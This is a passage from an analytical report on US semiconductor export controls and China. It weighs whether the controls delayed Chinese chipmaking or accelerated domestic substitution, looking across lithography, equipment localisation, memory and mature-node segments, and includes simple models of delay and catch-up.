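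With multi-patterning, a 7nm-class wafer needs roughly 100 exposures, so these machines could theoretically process about 2.2 million wafers a year. That assumes they run all 8,760 hours of the year, with no time for maintenance or breakdowns. At two-thirds of that rate, they could process about 120,000 wafers a month, still twice the 60,000 that Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to reach in 2026. Both figures also assume that every machine makes advanced logic, but fabs need immersion machines for memory and some mature chips too. Producing that much advanced logic would also require enough etching, deposition and inspection tools.

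The conclusion about logic dies still holds after these corrections. With the yield and die size in the earlier example, making 1.6 million dies takes about 3,200 wafers a month, or 5 percent of SMIC's expected capacity. With the 910C's larger dies and a yield of 13 percent, it takes about 13,000 wafers a month. Huawei is also equipping its own fabs. Chinese output of 7nm-class logic could therefore grow quickly, and much of the delay in volume at that node class may be temporary.

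Making more 7nm-class dies does not shorten SMIC's lag behind TSMC at newer nodes, and it yields more AI processors only if Huawei can get memory for them. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would still produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028.

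The growth in logic output also depends on ASML continuing to service its immersion machines, which need specialised maintenance about every six months, according to the American Enterprise Institute.

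## Whether the controls sped up domestic substitution

Chinese fabs still depend on foreign lithography machines and the engineers who service them. The controls gave the fabs a strong reason to reduce that dependence, so they may have caused some of the growth of Chinese toolmakers since 2019. In *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell of CSIS call faster domestic substitution the controls' principal effect. But Chinese toolmakers were already growing fast and receiving state money before 2019, so the controls can explain only part of their later growth.

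### Why a fab would test a Chinese tool

Before using a new tool in production, a fab has to qualify it by running test wafers and checking that yield doesn't fall. This takes engineers' time and space on the production line. As long as Chinese fabs could buy the best foreign tools whenever they wanted, they had little reason to test domestic ones.

Uncertain supply changes the calculation. Testing a Chinese tool is worthwhile if:

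chance of losing the foreign supplier × chance that the Chinese tool passes × loss avoided > cost of the test

Suppose, with invented numbers, that testing a Chinese etching tool costs a fab $5 million and the tool has a 50 percent chance of passing. A qualified replacement would save the fab $100 million if its foreign supplier stopped deliveries. If the fab puts the risk of a cut-off at 2 percent, the expected benefit of the test is $1 million, so it doesn't run it. At a risk of 20 percent, the expected benefit rises to $10 million and the test is worth running. A fab that makes only mature chips and can still legally buy American tools may therefore test Chinese ones because it fears that the next set of rules will cut off its supply, even if that never happens.

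If a Chinese lithography machine, by contrast, has only a 5 percent chance of passing, the expected benefit at the same 20 percent risk is $1 million, and the fab still won't test the machine unless the government pays for the test or orders the fab to run it.

Even a failed test can help a toolmaker, because its engineers learn how the tool behaves in a working fab. If the tool passes, orders help pay for research. Testing can be expensive. Naura's revenue grew about 31 percent in 2025, but Quartr's *NAURA Technology Group (002371) H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026) reports that its R&D expenses rose 47 percent and its profit fell slightly. Gross margin also fell, from 42.9 to 40.1 percent, because of the cost of validating new products and upgrading components.

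In 2025, Washington restricted exports of chip-design software to China for a few weeks, which provides an unusually clean example of how Beijing responds to controls. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, Beijing moved funding to Chinese software companies and remained just as determined to replace American software after Washington lifted the restriction. The restriction was too short to do much lasting damage to Chinese chip design, but it changed how Beijing spent its money. It is too early to say whether Chinese design software is better as a result.

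### Localisation shares for chipmaking equipment

CSIS puts Chinese suppliers' share of China's chipmaking equipment market at 10–15 percent before the controls, 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* cites China's semiconductor industry association for the same 2025 figure and gives about 10 percent for three years earlier. State support began in 2014, but CSIS notes that the share stayed low through 2021 because few customers wanted the tools.

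The share has probably risen, but not as steeply as these figures suggest. They are hard to reconcile with the 9.6 percent that Gregory Allen calculated for 2023. If the share had jumped from 9.6 to 25 percent in 2024, a year of record Chinese spending on equipment, Chinese toolmakers' sales would have grown at least 2.6-fold, but sales at Naura, the largest of them, grew by 35 percent. The two figures must cover different equipment or suppliers, so joining them into one series exaggerates the increase.

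The rise from 25 to 35 percent is easier to believe. Share grew by 40 percent in a year when Chinese spending on equipment fell. If spending fell by 7 percent, Chinese toolmakers' sales would have grown by 30 percent, close to the growth Naura and AMEC reported.

CSIS says the 35 percent figure exceeds a Made in China 2025 target of 30 percent. If CSIS means the target in the 2015 roadmap, that target applied to equipment for 20nm to 14nm processes. The 35 percent figure covers all equipment, including tools for much older processes, so it doesn't show that China reached that target.

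Domestic shares also differ by type of tool. Tom's Hardware reports more than 40 percent for etching and thin-film deposition, 25 percent for measurement and inspection, and 18 percent for lithography, mostly for older chips and packaging. American companies are leading suppliers of etching, deposition, and inspection tools, so Chinese fabs have a similar reason to replace all three. The lower share for inspection suggests that substitution also depends on how hard a tool is to make.

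CSIS thinks the gains in etching and deposition probably come from mature nodes. Naura, for example, reportedly supplies 60 percent of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces for SMIC's 28nm production. American companies could still sell most equipment for mature chips, so blocked imports explain little of this growth. Fabs may have switched because they feared future restrictions, because officials told them to, or because Chinese tools had become good enough for the price. The first reason is an effect of the controls on substitution, while the third might have applied without them.

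American toolmakers told CSIS in 2025 that their sales in China were rising, but significantly less than they would be if Chinese fabs weren't deliberately replacing American equipment. This is a direct claim about the counterfactual, but the companies have an interest in looser controls.

Huawei's purchases are a reason not to overstate the switch to domestic equipment. SemiAnalysis estimated that the company's network of fabs would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, more than half of it from American companies. Huawei has more reason than almost any other Chinese company to avoid American suppliers, but it apparently still wanted their tools while it could get them.

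### Market share without better products

A Chinese supplier can gain market share simply because its foreign competitors have to leave. The numbers below are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign AI chips sold in China | 1,600,000 | 400,000 |
| Chinese AI chips sold in China | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Total | 2,000,000 | 800,000 |
| Chinese share | 20% | 50% |

Chinese companies sell the same number of the same chips in both years, while their customers end up with 60 percent fewer chips in total. The companies' share rises only because the controls deny those customers foreign chips.

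TrendForce, a market research firm, forecasts that Chinese suppliers will hold half of China's AI chip market in 2026. Some of that share comes from higher output. CSIS reports that Alibaba has delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E processors and that at least nine Chinese companies have each shipped or received orders for more than 10,000 AI chips. But Nvidia has almost entirely left the Chinese market since 2024, and Chinese suppliers would have gained share from its exit even if they had made no more chips than before.

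Beijing is responsible for part of that exit. According to CSIS, the government has encouraged companies to avoid American processors unless absolutely necessary and has reportedly planned to cap imports of advanced AI chips. If the H200 stays out of China for this reason, Chinese suppliers could hold more than half the market without making any more chips than TrendForce expected.

Official pressure also affects the figures for tools. Tom's Hardware reports that since the end of 2025, fabs adding capacity have had to buy at least half of the new equipment from Chinese suppliers. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. CSIS says the government has reportedly directed companies to buy Chinese chips and tools that are less advanced than foreign ones. Under such rules, a higher domestic share may show only that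 companies are obeying them.

Repeat orders from fabs that are free to choose, sales outside China, or good yields on an advanced production line would be better evidence of quality. Still, a compulsory purchase can lead to a better tool later, because it gives the toolmaker the same feedback and revenue as a voluntary one.

### Toolmakers' revenue before and after the controls

Total revenue can be misleading, as AMEC's accounts show. Its revenue grew 59 percent in 2017 and 69 percent in 2018, from 610 million yuan in 2016 to 972 million and then 1.64 billion, according to its 2019 share prospectus. In the first half of 2020, after the United States added Huawei to its Entity List, growth was only 22 percent. He Maofei, a stock analyst, partly credited that growth to faster substitution amid friction between the United States and China, but AMEC had grown much faster before the friction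 began.

However, most of AMEC's early growth came from equipment for making LEDs, which rose from under 3 percent of its revenue in 2016 to 55 percent in 2017. The share from etching tools fell from 77 percent to 30 percent, which implies that revenue from them dropped from roughly 470 million yuan to 290 million. AMEC attributed this drop to its Chinese chipmaking customers' purchasing plans. Its rapid growth before 2019 is therefore poor evidence that Chinese fabs were already switching to domestic tools.

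Naura's figures cover a longer period and allow a simple trend-break test, which extends the company's growth rate from before the controls. According to NAURA's *2019 年年度报告* (2020), its annual report, revenue was 2.22 billion yuan in 2017, 3.32 billion in 2018 and 4.06 billion in 2019. That is average growth of 35.1 percent a year, so:

expected revenue = 4.06 billion yuan × 1.351^(years since 2019)

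The table compares this with actual revenue and also shows two other trends that an analyst might have chosen. Actual revenue for 2020 to 2024 comes from Stock Analysis' *NAURA Technology Group Co., Ltd. (SHE:002371)*. All figures are in billions of yuan.

| Year | Actual | Growth of 2017–19 continues (35.1%) | Growth of 2017–18 continues (49.5%) | Growth of 2019–22 continues (53.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
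| 2019 | 4.1 | – | 5.0 | – |
| 2020 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 7.4 | – |
| 2021 | 9.7 | 7.4 | 11.1 | – |
| 2022 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 16.6 | – |
| 2023 | 22.1 | 13.5 | 24.9 | 22.6 |
| 2024 | 29.8 | 18.3 | 37.2 | 34.6 |
| 2025 | 39.4 | 24.7 | 55.6 | 53.2 |

If Naura's 2017–19 trend is extended, its revenue in 2025 was 59 percent higher than it would have been without the controls. If the controls are assumed to have mattered from 2019, so that only 2018's growth is extended, revenue was 29 percent lower than expected. The sign changes because growth was slower in 2019 than in 2018, and the second estimate leaves 2019 out. Assuming that the controls began to matter in October 2022 also gives a shortfall, of 26 percent.

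The shortfalls don't show that the controls hurt Naura, since few companies can keep growing by 50 percent a year. The 35 percent trend is the most reasonable of the three, but it rests on only two years of growth. It may also be too high, because growth usually slows as a company gets larger, and in that case the test understates what Naura gained.

A forecast from the time is a useful check because it reflects more than past growth. In 2019 the stock analysts Xie, Shi and colleagues forecast that Naura's revenue would be 5.94 billion yuan in 2020 and 7.16 billion in 2021. Actual revenue was about 2 percent above the forecast in 2020 and 35 percent above it in 2021. That would fit a substitution effect after the US added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, but it would also fit the worldwide chip shortage of 2021, which encouraged fabs in many countries to buy more equipment. The analysts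 wrote their note after late April 2019, so they may already have allowed for Huawei's listing that May.

Other causes could also explain why Naura beat the 35 percent trend:

- **More fabs.** Xie and colleagues expected China to build 26 fabs between 2017 and 2021, nearly 40 percent of those planned worldwide. Naura would have sold more tools to them even at a constant market share.
- **Other products.** Naura's total revenue includes electronic components and equipment for solar cells.
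- **Acquisitions.** In 2025 it bought controlling stakes in two other companies, Kingsemi and Chengdu Guotai Vacuum, which added revenue without any fab having to buy more Chinese tools.

A larger market cannot explain all of Naura's growth, though. Bonnet and colleagues' estimates imply that suppliers outside the United States sold China about $17 billion of equipment a year before the controls. China spent $49.5 billion in total in 2024. The two figures don't cover exactly the same equipment, but they suggest that the market grew less than threefold. Naura's revenue grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2024, so it must have taken market share from foreign companies or from other Chinese ones.

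The test also measures only the net effect of the controls on Naura's sales. It cannot separate the effect of gaining customers from the effect of losing American parts and advice.

### The third chip fund

China's 2024 chip fund has $47.5 billion, about $26 billion more than the first national fund had secured by 2017. The controls caused all of that increase only if Beijing would not have raised its spending from one round to the next without them.

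The fund's choice of investments may be better evidence of the controls' effect than its size. In March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of YMTC, Naura and the design-software company Empyrean called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and wanted the government to consolidate it. Tom's Hardware reports that the fund is now shifting money towards lithography and design software. The shift looks like a response to the controls, because foreign suppliers dominate both fields and Washington has restricted both.

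### Chinese lithography machines

The table gives the latest stage reported by September 2026 for each Chinese lithography machine, distinguishing prototypes from machines on trial in a fab and machines in routine production. Reports often treat all three as the same achievement.

| Machine | Stage | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV machine from SMEE, a state-owned toolmaker | In production | 90nm-class chips |
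| Immersion DUV machine from Aishengna | First few machines made, on trial in fabs | Reportedly 28nm-class features in one exposure |
| EUV machine in Shenzhen | Prototype | Produces EUV light but no chips |

Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company founded in August 2023, took over engineering teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report from July, calls Aishengna's output mass production, but the plan was for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML typically ships about 130 immersion machines a year. A day after the Reuters report, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines.

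The Chinese machines will almost certainly process far fewer wafers than the same number of ASML's. Reuters' source considers the machine far from matching ASML's models, and the Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's earlier version with a model that ASML launched in 2008. Multi-patterning also needs very accurate overlay, the alignment of each exposure with the ones before it. ASML's best immersion machine is accurate to 2.5 nanometres, but no one has published a figure for the Chinese machine. If the Chinese machines worked as well as ASML's, even a few would be useful. Five could process about 7,000 wafers a month and 20 about 27,000, on the earlier assumptions of about 100 exposures per 7nm-class wafer and two-thirds running time.

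Analysts at JP Morgan warned in July that making a handful of machines is very different from making ones that run reliably over thousands of wafers. *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) quotes an economist who also thinks the challenge now is to manufacture reliably and achieve competitive yields. Many critical parts for the Chinese machines still come from Japan, so new controls could stop production of these machines as well as sales of foreign ones.

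China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025 and 20 percent in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. An end to stockpiling and strong demand in other countries are more likely causes than replacement by Chinese machines, because the five on trial are too few to explain such a large fall.

The EUV machine is much further from production. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a prototype that former ASML engineers completed in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. The prototype uses parts from older ASML machines and restricted components from Japan's Nikon and Canon. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001 and did not reach commercial chips until 2019, but the Chinese engineers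 have the advantage of copying a machine that already works.

Optics are the main problem because the researchers have struggled to obtain anything like the mirrors Zeiss makes for ASML. The light source also needs work. Tom's Hardware reports that one Chinese team has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with roughly 600 watts in ASML's production machines. A second team converts 3.4 percent of its laser energy into EUV light and would need about 5.5 percent for commercial use.

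The timing of the EUV project suggests a substitution effect. Reuters describes it as the result of a six-year programme, which puts its start around 2019, when the Dutch government let ASML's licence for SMIC lapse. That year China also began a recruitment drive for chip experts working abroad, offering signing bonuses of at least 3 million yuan. But the 2015 roadmap had already called for Chinese immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. The immersion machines arrived late, and the EUV machine would at best be about on time.

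China has therefore not produced either machine sooner than it intended to before the controls. The controls could still have sped up the work, since earlier Chinese plans often failed outright and Chinese engineers might have missed both dates by more without them. But Reuters' sources said that the restrictions had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years.

### Acceleration or a drive already under way?

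CSIS's argument that the controls sped up substitution rests mainly on fabs' willingness to buy Chinese tools. Years of subsidies had not led fabs to buy many, so subsidies alone cannot explain the later rise in localisation shares. YMTC's effort to remove American suppliers, which began in 2019, and Naura's unexpectedly high revenue in 2021 fit this explanation. A report covered in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion.

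Other evidence suggests that the drive was already under way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points to a 2016 Chinese strategy that identified foreign control over key technologies as a problem. In April 2019, a month before Huawei's listing, NAURA planned to raise up to 2.1 billion yuan, partly to develop and produce advanced chipmaking tools (NAURA 2019). A regulator was already asking about the size of its government subsidies. The pattern across tool types also looks like ordinary industrial catch-up, which starts with the easier products. Solar equipment followed a similar course without any American controls.

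The disagreement is partly about whose behaviour changed. Before 2019, the government already wanted Chinese tools and toolmakers were already developing them. Many fabs did not want to use them, and the controls probably changed that. The evidence that the controls sped up substitution is therefore fairly good for etching, deposition and other tools that Chinese companies could already make to an acceptable standard. It is weaker for lithography, because very few Chinese lithography tools are available even to fabs that want them.

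Changes that followed the controls may also have had other causes. CSIS notes that China's chip output fell by 9.8 percent in 2022 following the controls, but the broad rules came out only in October, when worldwide demand for chips was already falling. New fabs, subsidies and cheaper Chinese tools could likewise have contributed to any rise in domestic purchases after 2022.

The claim that acceleration was the controls' main effect requires comparing it with the denial effect, and CSIS doesn't estimate either one. Its report accepts that the controls limited China's ability to make chips beyond the 7nm class, the segment they mainly targeted. Charles Wessner gives more weight to delay in a later CSIS report, *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026), which argues that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership.

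## How the gap can widen and narrow at once

The controls can delay China and speed up substitution, because they may hold back one part of its chip industry while helping another. They may also narrow the gap measured in years while widening it in output or cost, or set China back at first and speed it up later.

### Differences between segments

The table separates what has happened to the gap since 2019 from what the controls probably did to it. High confidence means new evidence is unlikely to reverse the direction of the effect, and low confidence means it easily could.

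| Segment | How strict the controls are | Gap since 2019 | Likely effect of the controls | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | Very strict: no EUV, and no American tools or engineers for advanced fabs | Similar or wider in years | Widened the gap | High |
| Mature logic | Light: fabs can still buy most tools | Narrower in output | Narrowed the gap | Low |
| NAND flash | Strict: no American tools for chips of 128 layers or more, and YMTC is on the Entity List | Narrower in years and output | Widened the gap in years | Medium |
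| DRAM | Partial: CXMT can still buy American equipment | Narrower in output | Widened the gap slightly | Low |
| HBM | Strict on imported memory, partial on tools | Narrower in years, still very wide in output | Widened the gap | Low |
| Lithography machines | Strict on EUV and on some parts | Slightly narrower in years for immersion DUV | Unclear | Low |
| Etching and deposition tools | Strict for advanced fabs, light for mature ones | Narrower in output | Narrowed the gap | Medium |

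In NAND flash and DRAM, Chinese companies have moved closer to their competitors, but they would probably be closer still without the controls. A restricted company's progress therefore doesn't show that the restriction had no effect.

The same rule can also widen the gap in one segment and narrow it in another. When American toolmakers pulled their staff out of YMTC in 2022, YMTC lost expert help, but it also became more eager to buy from Chinese toolmakers. The harm to a chipmaker depends largely on whether it can replace what it loses. SMIC has no replacement for EUV machines, but YMTC doesn't need them to make flash memory.

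### Mature logic

CSIS reports that Chinese capacity for mature chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025 and now makes up about half of the world total. SMIC's revenue passed $3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, giving it 5.4 percent of the foundry market, just behind Samsung's 5.9 percent, according to 金融界's *TrendForce：二季度全球前十大晶圆代工厂合计产值接近534.9亿美元 再创新高* (2026). Smaller Chinese foundries are growing too. DIGITIMES's *China's Nexchip breaks into foundry top eight after AI demand lifts market* (2026) reports that Nexchip overtook Taiwan's Vanguard in the first quarter.

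The controls may have contributed in two ways. Fabs that could not buy tools for advanced chips could spend the money on mature chips instead. *全球十大晶圆厂中国占3席！日媒感叹：成熟芯片赛道被中企卷翻了* (凤凰网科技, 2026), which summarizes a Nikkei report, attributes this shift to the controls. Chinese buyers of mature chips also switched to domestic suppliers, partly because they feared that later rules would cut off foreign suppliers.

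But most of the growth in CSIS's comparison happened before October 2022, and much of the recent growth has causes other than the controls. In February 2026 TSMC and Samsung announced that they would reduce or close some lines for 8-inch wafers, an older and smaller size, to concentrate on larger wafers. Many of their customers moved to Chinese fabs. SMIC also gained from laptop makers stocking up early and from a worldwide memory shortage.

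China's position is weaker in cost than in output. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, finds that Chinese foundries ran at full capacity in the first half of 2026, raised prices and made money on mature chips. But Wang (2026), in *CanSemi IPO exposes strains in China's mature-node chip push*, describes a Guangzhou foundry with negative gross margins, whose chips cost more to make than they sell for. Such a foundry adds to China's output only as long as investors or the state cover its losses.

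### NAND flash

NAND flash keeps data when the power is off, so phones and solid-state drives use it for storage. Chipmakers once fitted more data on a chip by shrinking the memory cells, which required finer lithography. When that approach reached its limits in the early 2010s, they began stacking the cells in layers. Since then, as 虎嗅网's *长江存储IPO，会是“王者归来”序章吗* (2026) explains, competition has depended mainly on etching, deposition and bonding. YMTC makes the memory cells on one wafer and the control circuits on another, then bonds the two wafers.

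YMTC began volume production of 64-layer flash memory chips in 2019 and launched a 232-layer chip in 2022, matching the best in the world. It had also passed Apple's tests to supply flash for iPhones. The October 2022 rules then restricted its access to American tools, and the US added it to the Entity List that December.

YMTC kept advancing anyway. 虎嗅网 reports that its current chips have 267 layers, while 华尔街见闻's *中国存储穿越被围堵的10年* reports 294, perhaps because some counts include layers that store no data. For 2024, 华尔街见闻 puts Samsung at 290 layers, SK Hynix at 321 and Micron at 276. YMTC therefore trails all three if its chips have 267 layers, but only SK Hynix if they have 294. Samsung is preparing to produce chips with 430 layers.

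Between 2019 and 2022 YMTC added 56 layers a year. At that rate it would now have more than 450, more than any company makes, so extending the trend would exaggerate the harm from the controls. A more cautious baseline is that YMTC would have stayed level with the leader. Against SK Hynix's 321 layers, the shortfall is 27 to 54 layers, which is less than one generation.

YMTC's output has grown much faster than its competitors'. The research firm Counterpoint puts YMTC's share of world NAND revenue at 9 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and 14 percent a year later (권 (2026), *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위*). YMTC's revenue rose from 18.7 billion yuan in 2023 to 63.2 billion in 2025 (Nordqvist (2026), *YMTC parent seeks 33 billion yuan in Shanghai IPO after profit surge*), but market share is a better guide here because high prices have lifted every supplier's revenue. The average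 NAND price rose by 55 percent in the second quarter of 2026 alone (권 (2026), *中 YMTC 낸드 성장세 거세...日 키옥시아 따라잡고 삼성·하닉 추격*).

YMTC's loss of 19 billion yuan in 2023, the first full year of the broad controls, is equally poor evidence of harm. Memory prices had slumped worldwide, and 财经网's *全球第三，中国第一！科创板又一巨型IPO获受理* (2026) reports that YMTC wrote down its unsold stock by 11 billion yuan.

The clearest lasting harm is the loss of foreign customers. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC breaks into the top three NAND makers for the first time* reports that YMTC ranked third in shipments in the second quarter of 2026 but fifth in revenue. Server drives bring the highest prices, and the Entity List keeps YMTC out of Western servers. The effect on revenue may be modest, however. Counterpoint's latest figures give YMTC 16.5 percent of shipments and 14 percent of revenue, so it earned about 15 percent less per unit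 of storage than the average supplier. Counterpoint first estimated YMTC's share of shipments at only 14 percent, which would imply no shortfall.

The controls also pushed YMTC to test Chinese tools in volume production. According to 虎嗅网, Samsung and SK Hynix have since begun testing Chinese equipment in response to competition from YMTC. Their tests are better evidence of the tools' quality than YMTC's purchases, because both companies can still buy American tools for their fabs in South Korea.

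CXMT has also gained ground, but its case is less informative because it faced lighter restrictions. Li (2026) reports in *China memory catch-up broadens* that CXMT now mass-produces DRAM with high-k materials, insulators that reduce leakage in small transistors. 华尔街见闻 estimates that Chinese companies can meet 26 percent of China's demand for DRAM and 43 percent of its demand for NAND. It divides CXMT's and YMTC's shares of the world market by China's share of world purchases, which assumes that both companies sell everything in China.

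### Years, output and cost

The controls can also have opposite effects on different measures of the same segment. After Huawei lost access to TSMC, it had a strong reason to pay SMIC for expensive 7nm-class chips. SMIC may therefore have introduced them earlier than it otherwise would have, even though the controls made them harder to produce.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that without the controls a Chinese fab would launch a new node in year 6. By year 8 it would process 40,000 wafers a month and spend $100 on each working chip. With the controls, a desperate customer persuades it to launch in year 5, but a shortage of tools limits it to 10,000 wafers a month in year 8, at $250 per working chip. The controls have narrowed the gap at launch by a year, but they have also cut wafer output in year 8 by three-quarters and made each chip two and a half times as expensive.

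The gap can widen and narrow at once even on a single measure, such as revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, SMIC's revenue grew by 20 percent from the previous quarter and TSMC's by 12 percent. TSMC's revenue went from about 14 times SMIC's to about 13 times, so the gap narrowed as a ratio, but it widened in dollars, from about $33 billion to $37 billion.

YMTC's position also depends on whether the comparison uses its best product or its typical one. SK Hynix's best chip has more layers than YMTC's, but Li reports that YMTC has the more advanced mix of layer counts across everything it sells.

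### Delay first, faster catch-up later

A fab loses access to a tool as soon as a ban takes effect, though stockpiles can postpone the harm. Chinese toolmakers need years to develop a replacement. A simple model combines the two effects. Suppose that the controls immediately set China back by *d* years and then speed up its catch-up by *a* years per year:

net effect after *t* years = *d* − *a* × *t*

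The net effect reaches zero after *d* ÷ *a* years. With a delay (*d*) of three years and extra catch-up (*a*) of 0.3 years per year, China is still 1.5 years further behind after five years than it would have been without the controls. After ten years the gap is the same as it would have been without them, and after that it is smaller.

| Extra catch-up per year (*a*) | Years to zero if *d* = 3 | Years to zero if *d* = 1 |
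|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 0.4 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 1.7 |

Halving *a* doubles the wait, so a small disagreement about *a* can move the date by decades. A rate of 0.3 is probably too high for leading-edge logic, because it is added to the catch-up that would have happened anyway. China's lag shrank by about 0.4 years per year between 1986 and 2002, but foreign companies were responsible for much of that. The rate is more plausible for etching and deposition tools, where the initial delay was probably shorter too.

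The result also depends on the start date. Three years is a reasonable central estimate of SMIC's delay at 5nm, but that figure already reflects several years of substitution. If the net effect was still three years in late 2025, extra catch-up of 0.3 years per year would bring it to zero in about 2035. Starting the same calculation in 2019 would give 2029. The model also assumes that catch-up speeds up immediately. If *a* instead rises steadily from zero to 0.3 over the first four years, the net effect takes twelve years to reach zero instead of ten.

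A moving frontier doesn't by itself change the date when the net effect reaches zero, because it adds equally to the actual and counterfactual gaps. But the date moves later if each new generation of chips depends more heavily on tools that China can't buy. If this growing dependence adds *g* years of delay every year, the net effect reaches zero after *d* ÷ (*a* − *g*) years. With *g* at 0.1, ten years become fifteen, and with *g* at 0.3 or more, the net effect never reaches zero. Leading-edge logic may be such a case, because multi-patterning gets harder with every node. If the controls slowed the frontier itself, the date would come sooner.

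Tighter rules can move the date either way. Suppose that new rules in year 5 add two years of delay, so the net effect jumps from 1.5 years to 3.5. At the same rate of catch-up, the net effect reaches zero after almost 17 years. If the new rules also frighten more fabs into buying Chinese tools and raise *a* to 0.5, it reaches zero after 12 years. But later rules may add less delay than earlier ones. *Hard Then, Harder Now* finds that CoCom's controls grew over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged member countries to defect.

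Reaching zero doesn't make up for the earlier losses. In the original example, China is on average 1.5 years further behind during the first ten years than it would have been without the controls. The faster catch-up would have to continue for another ten years before the gains matched the losses. It might not last that long, since a country can't keep catching up once it reaches the frontier.

### What the public positions disagree about

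*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, argues that the controls give the United States a lasting advantage. FDD argues that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before the controls, which make it harder to achieve. Because Chinese AI processors are weaker, companies need more of them, along with more electricity and larger data centres, to match American performance. FDD expects that if Washington lifted the controls, Chinese companies would stockpile American parts, copy them and catch up faster.

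Wessner takes a middle position. He expects the controls to delay China but not to give the United States a lasting lead, and he wants Washington to combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. An earlier CSIS report he co-wrote calls the controls "at best a short-term palliative".

Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, argues that the controls are producing a stronger competitor. Castro, the president of ITIF, accepts that the controls have delayed Chinese projects and forced companies to use worse technology. But he points out that Huawei, protected from foreign competition, has expanded its research and production, and that Chinese developers increasingly write software for domestic chips.

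| | Main segment | Main measure | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDD | AI chips and the tools and memory needed to make them | Computing power and cost | From now for as long as the controls last |
| Wessner | The chip industry as a whole | Technological leadership | Delay now, no lasting lead |
| Castro | AI chips and software | Market share and dependence on American products | The long run |

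Much of the dispute is between claims about different outcomes at different times. Chinese AI companies could have less computing power today, as FDD argues, and Huawei could still be a stronger competitor in 2035, as Castro argues. Castro's market-share evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because part of the gain comes from Nvidia's exit.

One remaining disagreement is how much of the substitution the controls caused. FDD correctly points out that the drive began earlier, but that doesn't show that *a* is zero.

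*Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by the research firm Rhodium Group, shows how much depends on this. It projects the 2030 ratio of US computing power to the computing power Chinese companies can use, including foreign chips and rented capacity.

| | Chinese chip output grows slowly | Chinese chip output grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strictly enforced controls | 17 times | 5 times |

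In either column, strict controls leave the United States further ahead. But if strict controls cause Chinese output to grow quickly, and it would grow slowly under looser ones, the ratio is 5 under either policy and the substitution effect cancels the denial effect. Even then, the controls would not backfire by 2030 on these projections, though they might later. The ratio measures access to computing power, not how far Chinese fabs trail.

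FDD and Castro also disagree about what would happen if Washington relaxed the controls. Castro wants American companies to keep Chinese customers, but he acknowledges that Chinese agencies and industry associations have often opposed a return to American suppliers even after Washington eased its rules. If Beijing keeps discouraging such purchases, easing the chip controls will not restore much dependence on American chips. Chinese fabs, however, have bought foreign chipmaking tools in record amounts when they could. FDD's prediction that China would catch up faster under relaxed controls is therefore more convincing for tools than for chips.

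It is also unclear whether success in easier segments will carry over to harder ones. The earlier CSIS report predicts that Chinese companies will win customers with products nearly as good as foreign ones and invest the revenue in better ones. YMTC's work with Chinese toolmakers supports this for etching and deposition but provides little evidence about lithography, where Hsiao finds that the gap remains despite the foundries' profits. If the gains carry over, catch-up in leading-edge logic could speed up years after the controls began, and an estimate of *a* from the early years would be too low.

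Finally, people disagree about when an advantage matters most. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* argues that the value of the controls depends on whether transformative AI arrives within two or three years or takes a decade or more. In the example with a three-year delay, China would still be 2.1 years further behind after three years, but no further behind after ten. People who accept both numbers could still disagree about the policy because they expect AI to advance at different speeds.
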